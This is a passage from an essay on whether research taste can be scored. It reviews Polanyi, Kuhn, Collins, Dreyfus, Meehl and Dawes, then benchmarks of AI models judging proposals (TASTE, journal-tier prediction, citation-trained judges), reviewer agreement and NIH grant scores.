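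As evidence, he cited an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to react to those syllables before the shock came, but could not identify which ones they were. This supports the claim that a person can know something without being able to state it. However, the experimenters had chosen the syllables, so they could state the rule their subjects couldn't and use it to predict the reactions.

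In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) turned from the individual scientist to the scientific community, which he compared to a group assembling a giant jigsaw. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work alone, they make almost no progress, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. They do best working in sight of one another, so that each can respond as soon as someone else adds a piece. Scientists adjust to one another's published results in the same way, and Polanyi argued that a central authority directing them would bring progress almost to a standstill. On this view, the value of a problem keeps changing as the field develops, and the scientists working nearest to it notice first.

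Polanyi's example of failed central planning is less conclusive, because it shows that universities ignored a ranking of subjects but not that the ranking was wrong. In 1945, a British funding committee asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and thought the result vague and trivial. The Society eventually singled out seven proposals for new research schools, which seem to have had a negligible effect. One was for a school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester told Polanyi about it, although he was a chemistry professor there.

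His own alternative also relied on scientists to rank one another's work. He wanted universities to appoint the most eminent candidate, whatever the specialty, and funders to favour the scientists and subjects that scientific opinion judged most promising. He even thought scientists could compare the value of discoveries in astronomy and medicine through chains of overlapping expertise. He came closest to calling judgment inseparable when he wrote that discovery "comes only to a mind immersed in its pursuit", and that apprentices must learn research from a master because nobody can fully put its methods into words.

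### Kuhn, Collins and Dreyfus on expert judgment

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists can name what they value in a theory and still disagree about which theory is best. His 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five standard criteria: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists may apply the same criterion differently, and the criteria often conflict. Even on accuracy alone, each of two competing theories can have an advantage. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which explanation mattered more. Kuhn called the criteria values instead of rules because they influence a choice without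 determining it.

He saw an advantage in this. If all scientists used the same formula, they would all reject a young theory at the same time, and nobody would develop it long enough to find out how good it was. This is an argument against a whole field sharing one score, not against each laboratory using its own.

For his 1974 paper *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how practical knowledge passes between laboratories by following British ones that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. Successful builders had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, and an intermediary who had never built one was no help. The length of an electrical lead mattered, for example. Early builders did not realise this and so never mentioned it, but visitors who copied their layout got it right. The study is about carrying out a project,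 so it does not show that choosing one requires the same contact.

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins separated three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, perhaps because they don't know what a reader needs. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge is what people acquire only by taking part in a community, like speaking a language well. The length of the lead was relational, and the engineer's unlogged suspicion in the arithmetic example perhaps was too. A better record could include both. A sense of what a field finds interesting is closer to collective knowledge, which Collins thought hardest to give to a machine. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) also calls the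 judgment of editors and reviewers collective tacit knowledge, yet it reports that trained language models predicted journal tiers well above chance.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine* that beginners follow rules, while experts simply see what a situation calls for. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to add up numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own, although the addition left him little attention for reasoning about the game. The brothers concluded that programs built from experts' rules would not reach expert level. But a program can reach that level without imitating experts. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions.

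| Writer | Is the judgment unstated? | Is it unpredictable? | Is it inseparable from the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polanyi | Yes, because people rely on clues they don't attend to | No rules lead to discovery, but scientists can judge one another's work | Yes, for discovery |
| Kuhn | Scientists can name the criteria, but not weights that bind everyone | Shared criteria don't determine an individual's choice | He makes no such claim |
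| Collins | Yes, though people could write some of it down | A machine outside the community lacks collective knowledge | Builders needed contact with other builders |
| Dreyfus | Yes | Programs that follow experts' rules fall short | It takes long practice in the field |

Polanyi's own examples show that a judgment can be predictable, and separable from related work, even when the person making it can't explain it. He gives a formula for balancing a bicycle: the radius of the turn is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. The formula is useless to a rider, but an engineer could program a machine with it. He also describes medical students who struggle for weeks to learn to read lung X-rays and then can't put the skill into words. They need training in the field, but they don't need to have taken the X-ray or treated the patient.

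People may also learn to explain a judgment that they could not explain at first. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could tell that newborns were developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, including some missing from the medical literature. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, then used the cues to train new nurses. A laboratory could interview its engineers about suspicious training runs in the same way.

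### Simple formulas against expert judges

Evidence on whether models can match expert judgment goes back to Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl, a psychologist, reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information available to the judges but were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also report a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies comparing the two methods. Formulas did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and human judges did better in 8.

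Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even crude formulas can win. One of his examples covers 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. Faculty members later rated the students from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes tried to predict these ratings from each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. He put the three measures on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, against 0.19 for the admissions committee's own scores. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

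The table gives average correlations with the true outcome for this study and three others. Researchers made a copy of a judge by fitting a formula to that judge's own predictions. Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas with random weights per study, fixing only the direction in which each variable counted.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
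|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (29 clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (80 students at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (41 students at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (Oregon admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The copies did better than the judges because a formula always gives the same answer to the same information, while people often don't. A weighted sum could replace the judges even though they didn't calculate one in their heads, which is strong evidence that an unstated judgment can be predictable. It doesn't show that the copies had captured any special expertise, since random weights did about as well on average. The accuracy came from having the right variables and knowing whether a higher or lower value of each was better.

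Dawes thought that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. Dividing the job this way improved the prediction, but it still needed doctors who could recognise the features.

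The Oregon comparison has weaknesses. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. The figure also covers only admitted students, so it doesn't measure how well the committee screened out weak applicants.

### Why research is a harder case for formulas

Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for building a useful formula: an adequate set of variables, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the effort, and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Graduate admissions come fairly close to meeting them. But the outcome of a research project may take years to appear, people may disagree about its value, and the most original projects have few precedents.

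The number of cases is a serious constraint. Dawes estimated that fitted weights do better than equal ones only when there are 15 to 20 past cases for each variable. Ten variables would therefore require at least 150 finished projects, which would take 50 years for a researcher who learns how three ideas turned out each year. A funding agency could collect far more, but if one project in a hundred is a major success, a thousand projects would include only ten of the successes it most wants to find. In Weitzman's problem, rare large payoffs can determine which projects to try first, so a formula that sorts ordinary projects well could still give the wrong order. There is also no record of how rejected proposals would have turned out.

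Dawes anticipated the objection that distant outcomes might be different. He replied that everyone finds the distant future harder to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should deteriorate faster than people. For cases with no measurable outcome, his method was to let experts choose and rate the variables, then add the ratings with equal weights. Two researchers used it to settle a dispute over police bullets in Denver. Policymakers cared about stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three, and the bullet with the best equally weighted score had more stopping power and was less likely to injure than the one then in use.

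A laboratory could rate proposals for cost, chance of success and importance in the same way. But the ballistics experts were rating physical effects they understood well, while a rating of a proposal's importance is itself a forecast about research. The formula would combine the ratings consistently, but making them would still require most of the research taste.

Meehl also accepted that a rare fact can override a formula. If a professor goes to the cinema every week, a formula may predict that he will go tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The engineer's strange training curve could be a fact of this kind. Dawes claimed that formulas do better than people when both have the same codable information, but nobody had coded what the engineer noticed.

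### Which research decisions allow skilled intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked. They agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The situation must contain valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue prompts the person to remember the answer. They warn that a person's confidence in an intuition is an unreliable guide to whether it is right.

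Some experts do not rank options. Klein and his colleagues expected fire commanders to compare two plans, but found that the commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another plan only if they couldn't fix it. This shows that people can choose well without a ranking, but not that a ranking would be worse in research, where there is usually more time to compare options.

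Diagnosing a failed run probably meets both conditions. An engineer who sees hundreds of training runs a year often learns within days whether a strange curve came from faulty data loading, so her suspicion deserves some weight even if she can't explain it. Choosing the next experiment partly meets them, because results may come quickly but only for the experiment the team runs. Choosing a problem meets them least well. A researcher makes few such choices, waits years for the results, and may not be able to separate good judgment from luck or good execution. A team that abandons a project may never find out whether it was right to do so.

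A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found expertise among physicists and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers and personnel selectors. But Kahneman and Klein stress that professionals are usually skilled at only some parts of their job. A physicist who is excellent at spotting bad measurements may be no better than her colleagues at choosing a research programme, and her success with measurements could make her overconfident about programmes.

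Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease to the patients he had picked out. Similarly, a famous scientist who backs a new direction may bring it the money and students that make it succeed, then take the success as proof of good taste.

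Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to beat people where cues are weak, because a formula uses weak cues consistently. The cues for choosing research problems are weak, but the task lacks the measurable outcomes and similar cases needed to build a formula, so both formulas and researchers have too little feedback to learn from.

### When a field's standards should change

Defenders of tacit judgment can also object that a model of past judgments learns what a field has valued so far, while important work sometimes changes what the field values. Polanyi wrote that scientists assess problems mainly by their community's standards, though their own work may require the community to change those standards. He thought standards of plausibility and scientific value encourage conformity, while the value scientists place on originality encourages dissent.

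Kuhn's account of Copernicus, who placed the sun at the centre of the planets, shows the difficulty. Suppose an astronomer of the time had scored his system against Ptolemy's older, earth-centred one, with 1 point for each criterion it won and −1 for each it lost. The two tied on accuracy, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Copernicus lost on consistency, since a moving earth contradicted the accepted explanation of why stones fall. On simplicity, he tied if the test was the labour of calculating a planet's position, but won if it was the number of circles needed to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, which was one per planet instead of two. The total is −1 or 0, depending on what simplicity means. Kepler needed some other reason to work on the theory, and Kuhn points out that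 without one he would never have made it more accurate.

Human committees can make the same mistake, so the objection applies to any judge who uses settled standards. Those standards also prevent wasted effort. In 1947, the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up impossibly large energies to a metal wire. According to Polanyi, physicists could find no fault with the experiments but ignored them anyway, and apparently missed nothing. But quantum theory took eleven years to gain final acceptance. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good work, and thought this was justified by the need to keep out cranks. To know whether a model handles this trade-off worse than a committee, someone would have to count the errors of both, including unorthodox projects they accepted but should have rejected.

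Kahneman and Klein recommend that people supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment and watch for changes that could make it obsolete. They warn that this supervision is hard to sustain, because people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the judgments.

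## Scoring proposals before any work is done

Since nobody knows how a new project will turn out, people who build AI judges of proposals train or test them on a substitute label, such as an expert's opinion, a journal's decision or a citation count. A judge can look skilled when tested on one of these labels and useless when tested on another.

### How to build a judge

Building a proposal judge takes four steps: put the proposals into a standard form, choose a label, decide whether to score proposals singly or compare them in pairs, and measure how often the judge agrees with the label.

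A standard form stops the judge from rewarding a famous author or a long document. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues compressed every proposal to about 250 words covering the problem, the research questions, the deliverable and the approach. This loses information, including who would do the work, although Polanyi thought that a good problem for one team could be a bad one for another.

Scoring *n* proposals singly takes *n* readings, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For the 135 proposals that Baig and colleagues collected, that would be 9,045 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge reads each pair in both orders. In return, the judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 3 or a 4 means. The developer can still turn the comparisons into one score per proposal, as chess federations do with players, by choosing scores that fit

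P(*x* beats *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*))).

A proposal that scores 1 higher than another should then win 73% of the time.

The measured agreement depends on which pairs the developer includes. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and both follow a bell curve, the judge will put two thirds of randomly chosen pairs in the right order. If the developer keeps only pairs two standard deviations apart on the label, the same judge will get 79% right.

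### Expert preference

To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have led to those proposals, then write new proposals to answer them. They ended up with three proposals for each of 45 questions.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored these proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them rated each question. They first spent about six minutes per proposal working alone, then about four minutes per proposal discussing it with a partner and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair.

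| Agreement with the other pair | All judgments | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not help, and confidence helped only a little. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and then reported strong confidence. Those cases make up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons made after discussion. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so the partners seem to have learned something from each other that averaging did not capture. However, the samples are small, and the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons.

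Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize.
- In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.
- In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one of them did not know about relevant earlier work.
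- In 11%, the text was confusing or it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question.
- The remaining 19% had other causes.

A laboratory could remove many of these disagreements with clearer proposals and a literature search, and it could set the weights by policy. Different expectations about the facts are harder to remove because they are part of the judgment that the laboratory wants from its experts.

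For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a model's result depends a good deal on how well it agrees with those two people.

**The human baseline.** Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. Most of the proposal pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both. The estimate therefore takes each proposal's score from a separately chosen person and checks which score is higher. If a strict researcher gives the better proposal a 2 and a generous one gives the worse proposal a 3, the estimate counts this as disagreement, even if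 both would have preferred the better proposal.

Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement when the same other person had scored both proposals, but this was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 83% and the 77% therefore come from different sets of pairs as well as different methods, so the six-point gap does not isolate the effect of people using the scale differently. The 77% is also uncertain, because dropping other pairs to limit repeated proposals would have given figures from 70% to 82%.

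Even so, the 77% is encouraging for independent scoring, since it comes from combining different people's scores. But the researchers saw the three proposals for each question side by side, so it is not a pure test.

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the same scoring guide as the researchers and asked them to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%. The lowest score was 41% and the average was about 52%. Random guessing would get 50% on average, typically varying by about five points over 92 pairs. The best of 19 random guessers would be expected to score about 60%, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill by itself. Its improvement with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, is better evidence.

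Changing the instructions affected the results about as much as changing the model. Without the scoring guide, Fable 5 fell to 46%. Adding examples of the researchers' past scores raised Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 59% to 66%, but lowered Anthropic's Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations show that they often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked, and those preferences are a poor guide to proposals in general.

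Newer models did not reliably do better. Opus 5 and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, all released in July 2026, scored between 48% and 51%, while Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. Kimi K3, also from July 2026, scored 59%, close to Fable 5.

**Pairwise comparison versus single scores**

The most direct test of independent scoring is the version of TASTE in which models scored each proposal on its own, from 1 to 5.

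| Fable 5 | Low effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both proposals together | 48% | 60% |
| Scores each proposal alone | 46% | 58% |

A difference of two points is about two pairs out of 92. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Fable 5 was always given the original question when it scored proposals alone, but only half the time when it read them together. With the question always shown, its result for pairs is about 61%, which is still too close to 58% to show that seeing the other proposal helped.

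This is limited evidence for independent scoring, for two reasons. A judge that does little better than chance has little skill to lose when it scores proposals separately. The labels also come from subtracting one score from another, which assumes that each proposal's value doesn't depend on the others. In the arithmetic example, Scale became worth considering only because the team could run Repeat first. TASTE could not detect such an effect, because nobody asked the researchers which proposals would work well together. It can show only whether a judge assesses quality better when it sees two proposals together.

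Reading proposals together also caused some errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed Fable 5's stated probabilities by 4 points on average, and those of the least consistent model by as much as 25. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the more direct answer, contrary to the scoring guide. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. Hiding the question improved five leading models by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs.

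**Feature ratings and overall preferences.** The models' ratings of specific features may contain information about proposals that is missing from their overall preferences. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their importance ratings (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings matched the labels much better (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no influence on most of the models' preferences.

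The doctors in Dawes's example also recorded useful features of a biopsy and then combined them badly. A formula that gave more weight to novelty might beat the models' own overall judgments. It would need testing on new pairs, because a formula tuned on these 92 would fit their peculiarities.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the expert preference labels record what researchers expected after about ten minutes per proposal. The labels also don't account for a project's history. Short reviews may miss a lot, too. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection meeting for the fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of quick review and partly to the models' ability to write good proposals.

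A single score can also hide the difference between a good question and a good design. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* found almost the reverse, that AI agents were closer to researchers in their broad directions than in their concrete approaches. But *IdeaTaste* uses what a field went on to publish as its label, so a model can match a popular direction without finding a good question.

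### The publication record

Journals leave a much larger record of judgments than any panel could produce in a few hours. Gong and colleagues used this record to train judges in eight social sciences. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. A fixed procedure turned each article into a short pitch that kept the research question and theoretical framing but removed the methods, results, authors and journal. The judges had to name the journal's tier from the pitch, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

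Gong and colleagues ran their fullest test in management, using 120 articles published after June 2025. The most accurate model was Qwen3-4B, a small model that takes about an hour to train on one data-centre chip. After training on 4,479 pitches labelled with their tiers, it was right on 59.2% of the test articles. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members were individually right 36.2% of the time. Their majority vote, based on only about three votes per pitch, was right 41.6% of the time, excluding 31 ties. In the other fields, the best trained model scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology.

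**Tiers against pairs.** The untrained models did far better when Gong and colleagues showed them two management pitches and asked which was better.

| Judge | Naming one of four tiers | Choosing the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 before training | Near chance | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1 after training | 55.0% | 84.3% |

The untrained models could often tell which pitch was better, but they misplaced the boundaries between tiers. Six of the eleven never put any pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. A model that does this puts many pitches in the wrong tier, even if it ranks them reasonably well. Similarly, the human experts agreed moderately about which pitches were better, but hardly at all about which tier each belonged in.

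Much of the gain from training may therefore consist of learning where journals set their cutoffs. A director who only wants the best of ten proposals doesn't need those cutoffs. The results don't show that a judge must see proposals together, because Gong and colleagues did not ask untrained models for finely graded single scores. In TASTE, Fable 5 gave such scores and did almost as well with them as it did when comparing pairs.

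The management articles came from only 19 journals, so a model could work out the tier by learning which topics and theories each journal tends to publish, without judging the idea.

Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation by noting that untrained models did badly, even though they had probably read about journal rankings. But an untrained model might fail because it hasn't learned which topics and phrases go with which tier. Their test with shortened pitches is stronger evidence. When they removed much of the theoretical framing and the language about contributions, the trained GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2%, compared with 55.0% on full pitches. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had probably learned mostly from the wording.

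Shortening a pitch removes its style but leaves its topic. The management-trained GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% on the seven other fields, so most of what it had learned did not carry over. Some of what it learned could still be real taste, since a good question in management may not be a good one in economics. A more decisive test would be to train a model on some journals in each tier and test it on others in the same field.

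Standards also change over time. Another model scored 46.7% on the recent articles when trained on articles from 2015 to 2020, and 58.3% when trained on newer ones. The version trained on older articles predicted the top tier about 50% more often than it should have, perhaps because good journals have become harder to get into.

**Training with written reasoning.** Gong and colleagues also trained a model to write out its reasoning before naming a tier, and rewarded it for correct answers. It scored 40.3%, while the four management models trained directly on the tiers scored 55.0% to 59.2%. More reasoning did not help OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across all eight fields either. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that the judgment is tacit and that people can pass it on better through examples than explanations.

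The result might apply only to the method or label used. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning on TASTE, and models that learned to predict citations improved greatly through rewarded reasoning. Direct training also shows only that a model can learn a judgment without putting it into words, not that the judgment can't be put into words.

The publication record omits abandoned projects and articles that every journal rejected, although a research director has to spot such projects early. Authors also wrote each article after seeing the results, and may have changed the question to fit them. The tier partly reflects the quality of the methods and results, which the judge never sees. Gong and colleagues warn that the models may also learn journals' preference for safe work over novel work.

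The paper suggests using the models for triage instead of replacing reviewers. The trained models were right 94.6% of the time, on average across the eight fields, in the tenth of cases where they were most confident. A funder could let the model handle those cases and send the rest to people. The management experts' confidence did not predict whether they were right about tiers, which is one reason to prefer the model for triage.

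### Citations

Citations measure how much other researchers used a piece of work, which nobody knows yet when a journal decides whether to publish it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train models called Scientific Judge. They formed about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had clearly more citations than the other. The model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

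The largest version of the newer model family reached 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A pair counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so a judge that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score 0. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training period. It also reached 88.5% at predicting which of two machine-learning papers had higher peer-review scores. The gains from training persisted when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution, or by topic, so they did not depend only on recognising a famous group or a popular subject.

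However, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without any of this training. The training brought a much smaller model to the same level, but was not necessary for predicting citations well.

*TastyBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Parv Mahajan and two colleagues, seems to contradict this. They measured how quickly 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models gained citations in their first 15 months. Models then ranked the papers by comparing short summaries of their core ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all ranked them badly. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but they doubted that citations were a good measure and had no human scores for comparison.

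Three differences could explain the conflicting results.

**The pairs differ in difficulty.** Tong and colleagues used pairs from across science with clear differences in citations. TastyBench used papers on one narrow topic, all with at least 20 citations, and its ranking depended on close comparisons as well as clear ones.

**The judges read different texts.** An abstract usually reports results, which a summary of the core idea may leave out. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introduction and methods of the TastyBench papers, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, this means it ordered about 68% of all pairs correctly, and about 81% of pairs two standard deviations apart. That is similar to GPT-5.4's score on the other benchmark, although the two tests are too different to compare exactly. Introductions often discuss results too,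 so the model may have been judging finished papers instead of ideas.

GPT-5.4 is newer than the models that Mahajan and colleagues tested. Nobody can tell how much this matters without running the same models on both benchmarks.

A director choosing between proposals has no results to read, and shortlisted proposals are often close in quality. In both respects, the director's task is closer to TastyBench than to the test on which Scientific Judge did well.

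Citations have further weaknesses as a label. Tong and colleagues note that some influential papers attract few citations at first. A useful tool or survey can also get more citations than a deeper result, and a careful negative result may get hardly any. A judge trained on citations will tend to favour ideas that many people can use soon.

Tong and colleagues chose to compare ideas in pairs partly because they think comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one. When they used Scientific Judge to train another model to propose ideas, they compared every idea in a group with all the others and gave each a score equal to its share of wins. The score depends on the rest of the group, since an average idea will often win against weak ones. It can therefore be used to rank ideas within a group, but an idea that scores 0.8 in one group may be worse than an idea that scores 0.5 in another. Tong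 and colleagues used other AI models to check whether the resulting ideas were better, but did not test the ideas in experiments, so this check does not show whether high scores predict good results.

### How well human reviewers agree

The usual measure of agreement between reviewers is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

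A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Gong and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Lutz Bornmann and colleagues, which combined 48 studies of journal peer review and found an average kappa of 0.17. At that kappa, two reviewers who each accepted half of all papers would agree on about 58% of them. By the same conversion, the 53% agreement in TASTE before discussion is a kappa of 0.06, and the 77% agreement on the final set is a kappa of 0.54.

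Grant reviewers may do no better. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement about their quality. All 25 had eventually won funding, though, and reviewers find it harder to agree when none of the applications are weak.

Reviewers who agree barely more often than chance could still each be right noticeably more often than not. Suppose every pair of proposals has a right answer, and two reviewers each find it with probability *q*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². An agreement of 53% then corresponds to a *q* of about 62%, and an agreement of 77% to about 87%. But high agreement doesn't prove skill, since reviewers can share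 the same prejudice.

If disagreement comes from random errors, a laboratory can reduce it by averaging. When two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two groups of *k* reviewers have a correlation of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The management experts' agreement on how to rank the pitches was about 0.31. The formula gives 0.82 for groups of ten, so a large panel could produce quite stable scores, but those scores could still predict the label poorly. Gong and colleagues also tested 174 junior researchers, with about 21 ratings per pitch. Majority voting raised their accuracy from 31.7% to 40.8%, still far below the trained model's 59.2%.

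Averaging makes less sense when reviewers want different things. If one values novelty and another wants a project that is certain to finish, the proposal with the highest average may be one that neither likes much. A laboratory would do better to decide how much novelty it wants and ask reviewers to rate novelty and the likelihood of finishing separately. A whole field might prefer to keep the disagreement because, as Kuhn argued, a young theory needs some supporters before the evidence favours it.

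Low agreement between reviewers is a reason not to rely on one reviewer's score when splitting up the job of research direction, but it doesn't show that only the person doing the research can judge it. Showing that would require evidence that people with experience of a project predict its results better than equally skilled outsiders who read a good record of it. Reviewers of new proposals can't provide this evidence because the projects have no history yet. When the TASTE researchers disagreed about whether a technique would generalize, a small experiment might have settled the question, and the next choice would then have been between projects with some results.

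## Whether high-scoring proposals succeed when carried out

A panel's preference or a journal's tier records what people thought of a piece of research. To learn whether a score predicts which proposals will lead to good research, someone has to carry out the proposals and compare the results with the scores. This is slow and expensive, so there are far fewer studies of this kind.

### Grant scores and later output

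The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where expert committees score grant applications and the agency funds them roughly in order. Each application gets a percentile from 0 to 100, and lower is better. In 2015, two economists analysed about 137,000 grants that the NIH had awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants scored by the same committee in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Grants scored ten points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. Since the analysis adjusted for applicants' track records, the committees had apparently picked up on something else in the proposals.

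Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same records. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants with scores of 2 or better did earn more citations, but between 3 and 20, scores did little to predict citations. Even among the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% never produced a cited paper.

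Both readings can be right. The economists estimated a difference between averages, while Fang and colleagues examined how well a score predicts how one grant will turn out. Citations vary so much from grant to grant that a real difference in averages barely helps predict the result of any one grant. If a funder took the best-scored of every ten grants in the range that Fang and colleagues studied, instead of one at random, the average score would improve by almost eight points. At the economists' rate, that means about 13% more citations. This gain is worthwhile for an agency that makes thousands of awards, but a director who is choosing one project could easily do worse by following the score than by choosing at random.

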